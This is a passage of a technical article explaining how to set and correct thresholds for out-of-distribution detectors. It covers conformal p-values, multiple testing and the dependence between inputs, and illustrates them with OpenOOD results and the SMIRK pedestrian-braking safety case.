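Smoothing recovered much of the detection rate lost with validation sets of 50 inputs, but made almost no difference with sets of 500. It also didn't change the variation between validation sets. Deng and Fu drew 100 validation sets of each size and measured how much the distribution of in-distribution p-values varied between them. At the level where the sets differed most, the standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points for sets of 50, with or without smoothing, and 2.2 points for sets of 500.

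Deng and Fu's formulas show why. With n validation inputs, smoothing moves a p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), which is 2.0 points when n is 50. For an input whose true tail probability is 5%, chance variation in the validation set gives the p-value a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. With 500 inputs, these figures fall to 0.2 and 1.0 points, so the error that smoothing can correct shrinks faster than the chance variation, which remains. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation "does not generally substitute for a larger calibration sample".

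The simulation also shows that an unlucky threshold can make a detector look better than it is. With one validation set of 500 and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the ordinary p-values flagged 46.5% of outliers, while the exact tail probabilities flagged 44.1%. But the ordinary p-values also flagged 5.7% of in-distribution inputs. A tester who assumed that the false alarm rate was 5% would have credited the detector with an advantage that came from the threshold.

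### A bound for every threshold at once

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose the target before looking at the scores. Many testers instead compare several thresholds and pick the one that looks best. If each threshold's bound can fail for 5% of validation sets, the chance that at least one bound fails is larger than 5%. Bates and colleagues therefore derive bounds that hold for all thresholds at once. The tester chooses a risk δ, and all the bounds are correct for at least a fraction 1 − δ of validation sets.

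The method uses increasing numbers b₁, b₂, …, bₙ that are large enough that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of validation sets, the highest validation score has a tail probability of at most b₁, the second highest has one of at most b₂, and so on for all n scores at once. The tail probabilities behave like random numbers between 0 and 1, so the list depends only on n and δ and is the same for every detector.

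A new input with an uncorrected p-value of j/(n + 1) scores above the j-th highest validation score, so its tail probability is below that score's and therefore below bⱼ. The tester uses bⱼ as the corrected p-value. The list also converts the observed false alarm rate at any threshold into an upper bound on the true rate. The tester can plot this bound against the threshold before choosing a threshold.

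Many lists would satisfy the condition. The simplest adds the same margin, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), to every observed rate. For 1,000 inputs and a δ of 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, which is enormous for a detector with a target of 1%. The Simes correction keeps the small p-values closer to their original size and lets the large ones grow, since these never lead to an alarm anyway. With m equal to n/2, the formula for the upper half of the ranking is:

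bⱼ = 1 − (δ × product of (n + 1 − j − t)/(n − t) for t = 0, 1, …, m − 1)^(1/m)

For lower ranks, bⱼ is simply 1. The table compares the two corrections for 1,000 validation inputs and 90% confidence.

| Uncorrected p-value | With the same margin everywhere | With the Simes correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.0% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 2.5% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| 5.0% | 8.9% | 7.2% |

To keep the corrected p-value at or below 5%, a detector with the Simes correction may flag only inputs with an uncorrected p-value of up to 3.3%. A tester who had fixed the 5% target in advance could have flagged inputs with p-values up to 4.1% with the same confidence. The Simes limit is lower because the correction lets the tester choose the threshold later.

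The Simes correction remains strict even for very large validation sets. For a limit of 5%, the highest uncorrected p-value it allows never rises much above 3.75%. The Monte Carlo correction avoids this by using, at each rank, the smaller of the Simes value and a second bound that tightens as n grows. A computer draws many sets of n random numbers and adjusts the second bound until the combined list is as low as possible while still covering all ranks in a fraction 1 − δ of the sets. For 10,000 validation inputs and a δ of 10%, this takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

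### What the correction costs on OpenOOD

Novello and colleagues applied the Monte Carlo correction to the AUROC. For each threshold, they kept the measured detection rate but replaced the false alarm rate with its upper bound. The area under the resulting curve is the conformal AUROC. They calculated it for 18 detectors from OpenOOD at 99% confidence. The table shows the ordinary and conformal AUROC, in per cent, for three of them. The Gram detector scores an image by how the values in the network's layers vary together.

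| In-distribution data | Outliers | KNN | Maximum softmax probability | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.7 → 89.7 | 87.7 → 86.6 | 52.6 → 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 93.1 → 92.2 | 91.0 → 90.0 | 69.7 → 68.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 → 78.8 | 80.4 → 78.9 | 50.7 → 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 82.3 → 80.9 | 77.6 → 76.0 | 74.0 → 72.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 81.8 → 80.3 | 83.3 → 81.9 | 68.4 → 66.7 |
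| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 93.5 → 92.3 | 90.2 → 88.8 | 70.9 → 69.3 |

The correction lowered the AUROC of the 18 detectors by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. Novello and colleagues consider this drop significant, because new detectors often beat the previous best by a fraction of a point, but small enough for practical use. The conformal AUROC is deliberately cautious, which suits someone who has to certify a detector, but the researchers point out that it is not necessarily closer to the true value.

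All the detectors are tested on the same in-distribution images, so an unlucky sample affects them in similar ways. The best detector in each row of OpenOOD results stayed the best after the correction. The size of the correction therefore does not show whether one detector is really better than another. To compare two detectors, a tester still needs to know which images they disagree on.

A drop of one or two points in the AUROC may also give too favourable an impression, because the AUROC averages over every threshold, and most thresholds have false alarm rates so high that an extra point or two hardly matters. At the strict thresholds that many systems need, the bound can be a large multiple of the observed false alarm rate, as the Simes values for 0.1% and 1.0% show.

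Novello and colleagues also corrected the false alarm rate at 95% detection, which is FPR@95 under the opposite convention. For KNN with CIFAR-10 and near outliers, the correction raised the rate from 34.5% to 36.3% with 95% confidence, and to 36.7% with 99% confidence. Most of the increase comes from having a guarantee at all, since going from 95% to 99% confidence adds only 0.4 percentage points.

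The correction is much larger for small test sets. Novello and colleagues applied it at 95% confidence to ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets. On the Hepatitis dataset, it lowered the AUROC of isolation forest, a common detector for tabular data, from 70% to 54%, and that of a nearest-neighbour detector from 53% to 26%. The 26% means that there are too few data to establish that the second detector is better than guessing, not that it is worse.

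In all these results, the confidence applies only to false alarms. The detection rates still come from a finite sample of outliers, and the correction does not change them. In the earlier example of 30 misses among 200 outliers, knowing the false alarm rate more precisely does not make the miss rate less uncertain. A tester who wants 95% confidence in both rates at a fixed threshold can calculate each bound with 97.5% confidence, because the chances that each bound is wrong then add up to at most 5%.

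### Dependent inputs

The guarantee for a particular validation set needs a stronger assumption than the guarantee on average over validation sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the inputs must be independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable.

A false-alarm rate can be 5% on average over validation sets without being 5% for any one of them. For example, someone could shuffle 20 cards numbered 1 to 20, deal 19 as the validation set, and use the highest of those as the threshold. The last card exceeds the threshold only if it is the 20, which has a probability of 5%, so the guarantee holds on average. But the 19 cards determine the last one, so the probability of a false alarm given this validation set is either 0 or 100%.

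Real data are rarely so extreme, but they often come in groups, like the video frames of one deer. If 1,000 validation images are 100 frames from each of ten car journeys, the scores from one journey tend to be high or low together. The true false alarm rate on new journeys can then vary over a much wider range than the 3.7% to 6.4% in the table.

### When normal inputs change

Neither guarantee holds if the in-distribution inputs change. Suppose their scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. If a new camera raises every score by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 12.6%, and if it raises them by a full standard deviation, 26%. The error from a validation set of 1,000 is small by comparison.

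More validation data from the old camera would not help, and neither would a Simes or Monte Carlo correction, because they only describe the old distribution more precisely. A corrected threshold allows for slightly higher scores, but the tester cannot know whether the margin is enough.

The Beta law can still help detect the change. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses it as a reference for independent data from a constant distribution and measures drift by how far actual results depart from it. A tester can do something similar with deployment inputs that people have confirmed are normal.

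Suppose the tester set a threshold to flag 5% of 1,000 validation inputs and later applies it to 1,000 confirmed normal inputs. Without drift, the expected number of alarms is 50, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 because both samples contribute chance variation. Sixty alarms would be unremarkable, but 90 would be about four standard deviations above the expected number. Chance variation in the validation set is very unlikely to explain that many, so the tester should collect a new validation set from current inputs.

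## Testing many inputs against the same validation set

A detector in use may process thousands of inputs, and a person may have to check every alarm. When outliers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Bates and colleagues give the example of a system that flags suspicious payments, where staff review each flagged payment by hand and may have to contact the customer. The operator may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. If there are no alarms, the share counts as zero.

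### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. It requires a target rate q and the p-values of all m inputs in a batch.

1. Calculate the conformal p-value of every input in the batch.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Compare the i-th lowest with the limit i × q/m.
4. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its limit.
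5. Flag the i inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if no p-value meets its limit.

Suppose the batch has ten inputs and the target is 10%. The table shows the five lowest p-values, and the other five are above 30%.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 21% |
| Limit | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

The fourth-smallest p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the procedure flags the four inputs with the smallest p-values. These include the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit.

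A detector that flags every input with a p-value of 3.8% or less raises at most 0.38 false alarms on average in ten inputs, which is 9.5% of the four alarms. The procedure chooses the loosest threshold that keeps this estimate within the target, so the threshold is stricter when few inputs in the batch look unusual.

### Why the p-values are dependent

The procedure was designed for independent p-values, but p-values computed from the same validation set are correlated. If the validation set contains too few unusual inputs, every new input gets a lower p-value than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between the p-values of any two in-distribution inputs is exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of validation inputs. With 1,000 validation inputs, this is only about 0.001, but a large batch contains many pairs.

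The effect is serious for Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch of m inputs contains any outliers. The tester adds up −2 ln(p) over the batch and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff comes from the chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which the total follows if the p-values are independent. Sharing a validation set of n inputs makes the p-values correlated, which multiplies the variance of the total by about 1 + m/n. If the batch is three times as large as the validation set, the standard deviation doubles. A cutoff that should lie 1.64 standard deviations above the mean then lies only 0.82 above it, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20.5%.

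The table uses the large-sample formulas of Bates and colleagues with a nominal error of 5%. The last column gives the error that 10% of validation sets reach or exceed.

| Batch size relative to validation set | Average error | Error for the unluckiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Equal | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| Three times | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| Ten times | 31.0% | 99.2% |

Bates and colleagues also derive a correction, which divides the total's distance from its expected value, 2m, by √(1 + m/n) before comparing the adjusted total with the cutoff. This restores the 5% error rate on average over validation sets.

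The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs no such adjustment, because it still controls the false discovery rate when p-values tend to rise and fall together. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this kind of dependence if the in-distribution inputs are independent of one another and of the validation set. The average false discovery rate is then at most the target q times the share of in-distribution inputs in the batch. With a target of 10% and a batch that is 90% in-distribution, it is at most 9%.

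Storey's correction estimates the share of inputs that are in-distribution and divides the target false discovery rate by it. In-distribution p-values are spread evenly, so about half of them exceed 50%, while few outliers have p-values that high. If 449 of 1,000 p-values exceed 50%, the estimated share is (449 + 1)/500, or 90%, and the tester can raise the target from 10% to 11.1%. Bates and colleagues prove that the average false discovery rate stays within the original target.

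### False discoveries in seven datasets

These guarantees are again averages over validation sets. To see how much the false discovery rate varies between individual sets, Bates and colleagues repeatedly split seven datasets into training, validation and test data. The detector was an isolation forest, the validation sets had at most 2,000 inputs, and one test input in ten was an outlier. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction and a target false discovery rate of 20%, first to ordinary conformal p-values and then to p-values with the Monte Carlo correction. The guarantee for the corrected p-values should hold for at least 90% of validation sets. All figures are percentages, and "90th" is the false discovery rate that one split in ten exceeded.

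| Dataset | Ordinary: mean | Ordinary: 90th | Outliers caught | Corrected: mean | Corrected: 90th | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover | 9.9 | 29.7 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 14.8 | 0.6 |
| Credit card | 19.1 | 22.8 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 61.1 |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4 | 23.0 | 75.4 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 68.4 |
| Mammography | 18.7 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 5.9 |
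| Digits | 20.2 | 26.6 | 41.7 | 5.2 | 17.3 | 9.6 |
| Shuttle | 19.6 | 22.8 | 98.1 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 98.0 |

With ordinary p-values, the mean was close to the target or below it on every dataset, but one split in ten exceeded the target on six of the seven. The correction brought the 90th percentile down to about 20% or less. On Shuttle, the detector still caught almost as many outliers, probably because nearly all of them scored far above the threshold. On Digits, it missed more than three quarters of the outliers it had caught without the correction.

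On ALOI, the false discovery rate was low mainly because the detector hardly ever raised an alarm.

### When the p-values are too coarse

With 999 validation inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000. In a batch of 10,000 inputs with a target of 10%, the limit for the i-th lowest p-value is i/100,000, which reaches 1/1,000 only at i = 100. The procedure therefore flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs. The flagged inputs do not all have to have the minimum p-value. For example, 200 inputs with p-values of 0.002 or less would also meet the limit.

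Suppose the batch contains 40 outliers and a perfect detector scores all of them above every validation input. On average, about ten ordinary inputs will also score above every validation input. Roughly 50 inputs will then have the lowest possible p-value, and the procedure will usually flag none of them. With 2,499 validation inputs, the lowest possible p-value falls to 0.0004, and 40 inputs at that minimum are enough for the procedure to flag them. The tester would need 99,999 validation inputs to flag a single outlier on its own.

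Splitting the batch into smaller ones of 100 inputs lets the procedure flag outliers, but it also raises the share of false alarms. In a batch of 100, the limit for the lowest p-value is 1/1,000, so the procedure can flag even a single input. But the 10% target then applies to each small batch separately, and most of these contain no outliers. Over all 100 batches, the detector would flag the 40 outliers and about ten ordinary inputs, so about 20% of the alarms would be false instead of 10%.

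Corrected p-values are even coarser. With the Simes correction at 90% confidence, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.46%, so the procedure needs about 460 low p-values in the batch of 10,000. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that conformal p-values may be a poor choice when outliers are rare but very unusual. A method that models the distribution of the data can give much smaller p-values, but they are only as reliable as the model.

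### Several scores for one input

The same problem arises when a detector calculates several scores for one input and raises an alarm if any of them looks unusual. With 11 independent scores, each with a false alarm rate of 10%, an ordinary input would set off at least one alarm 69% of the time.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) combines up to 11 scores: Mahalanobis and Gram scores from several layers of a network, and the energy score. The detector converts each score to a conformal p-value, applies a stricter version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and flags the input if at least one p-value is significant under that procedure.

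The proof by Bates and colleagues applies to separate, independent inputs, so it does not cover this case. Here all the p-values describe the same image, and nobody knows how they depend on each other. Magesh and colleagues therefore divide every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K for K scores, which is enough for any form of dependence, and again by 1 + ε to allow for an unlucky validation set. A smaller ε gives looser limits but requires more validation data. For 11 scores, a target of 10% and an ε of 1, the limit rises from 0.15% for the lowest p-value to 1.66% for the highest.

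The table shows the percentage of outliers that a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 catches at a false alarm rate of 10%. The network has nine scores. The single Mahalanobis score comes from its second-to-last layer.

| Outliers | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy | All nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.0 | 90.0 | 42.4 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 82.8 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| LSUN | 84.1 | 81.8 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
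| iSUN | 83.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 96.3 |

The energy score was the best single score on three of the four sets but by far the worst on SVHN, so a developer who tested only on those three would have chosen it without seeing this weakness. The combination did well on all four. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm if at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds, detected only 83.3% of the SVHN images.

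Adding scores also has a drawback, because each one makes the limits stricter. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis and energy scores without the Gram scores detected 98.1% of out-of-distribution images. The validation images came from the training set, so the networks had probably already been trained on them, but the measured false alarm rates still stayed within the bound.

*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines p-values from seven networks rather than from several layers, using a form of Storey's correction. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the average miss rate at 95% acceptance fell from 11.1% for the best single network to 3.3%. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 48.8% to 41.3%. In experiments, the false alarm rate stayed near its target, but the paper does not prove a bound.

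### Claims about several scenarios

Multiple testing also affects the confidence intervals a tester reports for miss rates. Suppose a tester calculates a 95% interval for each of nine scenarios, the number in the experiment by Dang and colleagues. If the nine tests are independent, the chance that at least one interval doesn't contain the true miss rate is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, so the tester can't claim 95% confidence that all nine are correct.

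The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of claims. Each interval may fail with a probability of at most 5%/9, or 0.56%, so the chance that any of the nine fails is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The table shows the effect on a scenario with 200 outliers.

| Result | One scenario | Nine scenarios together |
|---|---|---|
| 30 misses, interval | 10% to 21% | 9% to 23% |
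| No misses, upper bound | 1.5% | 2.6% |

With nine scenarios, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.2. To show that the miss rate is below 1% in all nine, the tester needs about 520 outliers in each, instead of 300, with no misses.

The correction is needed for a statement such as "the detector misses fewer than 3% of outliers in every scenario", or when the tester picks out the best or worst result afterwards. A reader who cares about one scenario, chosen before seeing the results, can use the ordinary interval.

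### Decisions about whole batches

Sometimes the system has to decide about a batch instead of a single input, for example whether this week's records still resemble the training data. Bates and colleagues tested this by grouping inputs into batches of ten, with outliers in a tenth of the batches, and combining the p-values in each batch with Fisher's test. Because a batch is tiny compared with the validation set, the dependence between its p-values hardly affects the average error of a single test. With ordinary p-values and a target of 10%, they caught 96.8% of the contaminated batches on Digits, compared with 41.7% of individual outliers at the looser target of 20%. About half the inputs in a contaminated batch were outliers, which gave the test much more evidence, but an alarm does not show which inputs were the outliers.

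Fisher's test can use individual validation inputs because it assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent. If a detector calculates one score from the whole batch, the validation set must also consist of batches, because a new score has to be ranked against scores of the same kind. In the ranking argument, n is then the number of batches, however many inputs each one contains.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *When to Trust a PFN*. A prior-fitted network (PFN) takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. For each new batch, their method briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict a fixed set of labelled rows correctly and to change its earlier predictions on the batch. These goals conflict if the batch resembles the labelled rows. If it doesn't, the network can meet both more easily, so the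 method raises an alarm if the final error on the labelled rows is unusually low.

They set the threshold with 50 in-distribution batches of 128 rows each. The batches contain 6,400 rows if they do not overlap, but they give only 50 scores. With a target of 5%, the threshold is the third-lowest error, and the false alarm probability is at most 3/51, or 5.9%. Fifty scores are too few to meet a 1% target.

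Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 datasets with two networks, TabPFN and TabICL. They wanted an alarm only when a change in the data lowered the network's accuracy by more than 4.8 points. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Loss of accuracy (points) | Should raise an alarm | Batches flagged, TabPFN | Batches flagged, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Default | 2.8 | No | 100% | 24% |
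| Bank Marketing | 4.4 | No | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA | 4.5 | No | 73% | 3% |
| Camelyon17 | 8.9 | Yes | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | 11.6 | Yes | 46% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 15.6 | Yes | 71% | 71% |

The 5.9% bound applies only to batches from the original distribution, so the alarms on Bank Marketing do not contradict it. The data had changed, but the change did little harm. However, the bound does not strictly apply in these experiments, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for the retraining partly with known outliers. They report that a fixed learning rate detected changes about as well on average and kept false alarms on unchanged data close to the bound.

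### Decisions about objects in an image

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the object a class. If the system has to accept or reject each object, the validation set should consist of boxes. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows that even a validation set of boxes may not be specific enough, because the scores of familiar objects depend on the size of the box and on whether it touches the edge of the image.

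They sorted boxes into eight groups, by four sizes and by whether they touched the edge, and compared each new box only with validation boxes in its group. Before ranking, they also adjusted the scores for remaining differences in size. The table gives results for a Faster R-CNN detector with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. PASCAL-VOC contains everyday photographs and BDD100K contains road scenes.

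| In-distribution data | Validation boxes | False alarm rates across groups | Outliers missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | All together | 0.05% to 20.1% | 80.2% | 74.2% |
| PASCAL-VOC | Same group | 0.8% to 7.5% | 36.7% | 93.0% |
| BDD100K | All together | 0.0% to 36.6% | 38.8% | 94.4% |
| BDD100K | Same group | 2.6% to 5.8% | 19.1% | 96.3% |

A single threshold can meet a 5% false alarm target over all boxes while rejecting more than a third of the familiar objects in one group. Grouping by size alone did not solve this on BDD100K, where one group still had a false alarm rate of 36.2%.

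Grouping can also discard useful evidence. With a different object detector, Deformable DETR, it lowered the AUROC on BDD100K from 95.8% to 94.4%. Only 2.7% of familiar objects touched the edge there, compared with about a third of the outliers, so touching the edge was itself evidence that an object was an outlier. Grouping discarded this evidence because it compared edge boxes only with each other.

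Small groups make the p-values coarse again. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the validation set had more than 51,000 boxes, but the two groups with the largest boxes had only 68 and 97. With so few, a detector with a 1% target can never flag a box in either group. In road scenes, the largest boxes often show the nearest objects.

Lee and colleagues took their validation boxes from images on which the object detector had trained, and they treat boxes in the same image as independent. These boxes are probably not independent, because they share the same light and camera. Judging by the measured false alarm rates, this seems to have done little harm to the thresholds, but it makes the estimates less certain than they would be with the same number of independent boxes.

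If the system acts on the whole image, for example by handing control to a driver whenever any box looks unfamiliar, a 5% false alarm rate per box is much too high. An image with ten familiar objects would set off an alarm 40% of the time if the boxes were independent. The tester can instead give each image the score of its most unusual box and set the threshold on a validation set of images. This works however the boxes within an image depend on each other, as long as the images are exchangeable.

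## A detector in a safety case: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

A test with thousands of video frames may contain only a few independent trials, because each frame looks almost the same as the one before. This matters most when developers use the test as evidence that a system is safe.

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. SMIRK's defined use is deliberately narrow. The car drives on a country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The Swedish research institute RISE warns on its project page, *SMIRK*, that nobody should use the system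 in a real vehicle.

### Why the brake needs a detector

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps.

1. The radar finds an object ahead. If the car would hit it within four seconds, SMIRK examines the latest camera image.
2. A pedestrian detector, the neural network YOLOv5s, looks for a pedestrian and draws a box around it.
3. An autoencoder, described below, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data.
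4. A few simple rules check that the situation is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If nothing speaks against it, SMIRK brakes at full power. Otherwise it leaves the car to the driver.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which may be fatal, though the driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, in which SMIRK brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. The autoencoder is there to prevent ghost braking.

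The outliers are therefore objects that the pedestrian detector wrongly classifies as pedestrians, and an alarm from the autoencoder stops SMIRK from braking. If the autoencoder misses an outlier, the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, whereas a false alarm stops it from braking for a real one.

Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK never brakes for it, whatever later frames show. The camera supplies ten frames per second, or about 40 in the four seconds before a collision. If false alarms were independent across frames and had a rate of only 0.1% per frame, SMIRK would still reject about 4% of pedestrians at some point in those four seconds.

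### Scoring the contents of a box

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. SMIRK's autoencoder reduces each image to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size. Borg and colleagues trained it on their own simulated images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and others badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values.

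Suppose four pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. If the autoencoder reconstructs them as 0.22, 0.47, 0.8 and 0.45, the squared differences are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0 and 0.0025, and the score is their mean, 0.00095. If it reconstructs them as 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.0075. SMIRK's threshold is 0.004, so SMIRK accepts the pixels in the first case and rejects them in the second.

At first, Borg and colleagues scored the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a small object on the road hardly affected the average over so many pixels. They then tried three ways of scoring only the area around the box. Stretching the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

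In the terms used by Dario and colleagues, the whole-image version is better for recognising conditions outside the specification, while the box version, the only one SMIRK uses, is better for recognising objects unlike the training data.

### Different figures and shapes for each stage

Borg and colleagues took eight human figures and five geometric shapes from the simulator's catalogue and divided them among three sets of data.

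| Data | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual | Cylinder |
| Internal tests | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The developers used the development data to train the networks and set the thresholds, and the internal test data to check their own work. Nobody used the verification data during development, and engineers from a different company led the verification.

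The car stands still in every simulated run. Each human figure appears in 616 runs. In most of them it crosses the road at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, and in the rest it walks or runs along the road. Each shape appears in 20 runs, crossing from either side at one of ten distances.

Borg and colleagues used about 80% of the development images for training and the rest for validation. They kept all the frames of a sequence in the same set; a random split of the frames would have put nearly identical images of the same figure in every set. The same three figures and the same cylinder still appear in both training and validation.

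### Two thresholds set with cylinders

The pedestrian detector has its own threshold for how confident it must be before it reports a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues required at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m, and chose a confidence threshold of 0.448 to meet this requirement on the 27,843 validation images. On new figures and shapes, the detector gave 4.2 false positives per 1,000 images in the internal tests and 2.1 in verification. This is probably because its training data included cylinders, which it learned to ignore, but no cones or pyramids.

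For the autoencoder, they chose a threshold that rejects roughly as many validation samples as there are outliers, so the numbers of false alarms and misses are about equal. For example, if there are 60 outliers and the detector flags 60 samples, 55 of them outliers, it has missed five outliers and wrongly flagged five pedestrians.

As an odd side effect of the rule, the number of outliers in the validation set limits the number of false alarms. Cylinders appear in 0.23% of the development images, so roughly 60 validation images contain them if the proportion is the same there. Even in the worst case, the rule would allow only about 60 false alarms in nearly 28,000 images. With ten times as many cylinder images, it would allow ten times as many false alarms, even though the pedestrians and the seriousness of an error would be the same.

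If the scores separate pedestrians from cylinders completely, every threshold in the gap satisfies the rule, as with easy outliers in OD-test. But a threshold just above the pedestrians' scores could reject a new pedestrian who looks slightly different.

At close range, the scores of pedestrians and cylinders overlapped. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of close-up images in the training data. They compared the scores at all distances with those beyond 10, 20 and 30 m. The separation was clearest beyond 30 m, but switching off the autoencoder within 30 m would have removed much of the protection against ghost braking. They therefore switched it off only within 10 m. A shape that the autoencoder has rejected further away stays rejected when the car comes closer.

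### No ghost braking in verification

The table shows the results with and without the autoencoder. A predicted box is a false positive if its overlap with the correct box around a real pedestrian is less than half of the area the two boxes cover together. A box around a shape is always a false positive. The counts of shapes follow from the published results for separate groups of images.

| Measure | Internal, without | Internal, with | Verification, without | Verification, with |
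|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| Shapes among these | 428 | 0 | 306 | 0 |
| Pedestrians found correctly, all distances | 134,948 | 134,927 | 198,457 | 195,695 |

The autoencoder rejected every shape that the pedestrian detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues report that the 23 remaining false positives in verification are real pedestrians with badly placed boxes, mostly distant children who cover only a few pixels. Braking for them would be correct, so none of the 23 counts as ghost braking.

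With the autoencoder, the component produced 0.15 false positives per 1,000 images, well within the limit of one, but this rate depends heavily on the mixture of images. Only about 700 of the 158,066 verification images within 80 m show a shape. With ten times as many shapes, the pedestrian detector alone would have had a false positive rate roughly ten times as high. A better measure of the risk of ghost braking is the share of shapes that get past both networks, which was zero.

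### How many independent trials

The verification data contain 6,172 images without a pedestrian, and the component reported a pedestrian in none of them after the autoencoder's check. If these were 6,172 independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.05% on the rate of ghost braking.

But the results for separate figures show that 5,172 of these images show an empty road, because they come from moments in the pedestrian runs when the pedestrian was out of view. Only 1,000 images come from runs with a shape, 25 from each of 40 runs, which raises the bound to 0.3%.

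These 1,000 images are not independent either. A shape moves only 40 cm between consecutive frames, and little else changes except the clouds. If the component rejects a pyramid in one frame, it will almost certainly reject it in the next. Counting the 40 runs instead is more reasonable and gives a bound of 7%.

Even this may be too generous, because all the runs use the same two shapes. Before the autoencoder's check, the pedestrian detector had reported a pedestrian in 456 shape images. Borg and colleagues mention only pyramids among these mistakes. If all 456 were pyramids, the detector mistook about nine in ten pyramid images for a pedestrian, but never a cube. The result would then depend almost entirely on the shape, not on distance or direction. With two shapes as the unit, the upper bound is 78%, because a component that failed on 78% of all shapes would still have a 5% chance of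 passing both tests (0.22 × 0.22).

The evidence about the autoencoder itself is even weaker, because the autoencoder checks only what the pedestrian detector detects. The table gives the 95% upper bounds on the failure rate for both, assuming that only pyramids reached the autoencoder.

| Unit | Whole component | Upper bound | Autoencoder alone | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1,000 | 0.3% | 456 | 0.7% |
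| Run | 40 | 7% | 20 | 14% |
| Shape | 2 | 78% | 1 | 95% |

The internal tests add the sphere and the cone, and the autoencoder rejected both every time it checked them. If the developers did not adjust it after those tests, three shapes count as evidence for it, and the upper bound is 63%.

Whether to count runs or shapes depends on the claim. The tests are good evidence for a claim about cubes and pyramids on this simulated road, because the shape is then not a source of uncertainty and the runs systematically cover the possible distances and directions. For a claim about unfamiliar objects in general, the sample size is two, because the tests used only two shapes.

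When observations are partly dependent, statisticians calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. For N images in runs of m images each, it is:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the results for two images from the same run are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For 1,000 images in runs of 25, a correlation of 0.5 gives an effective sample of 77 images, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 44. The correlation cannot be estimated from the shapes in verification, because a test without failures cannot show how failures cluster. The tester has to assume a correlation or count runs instead of images.

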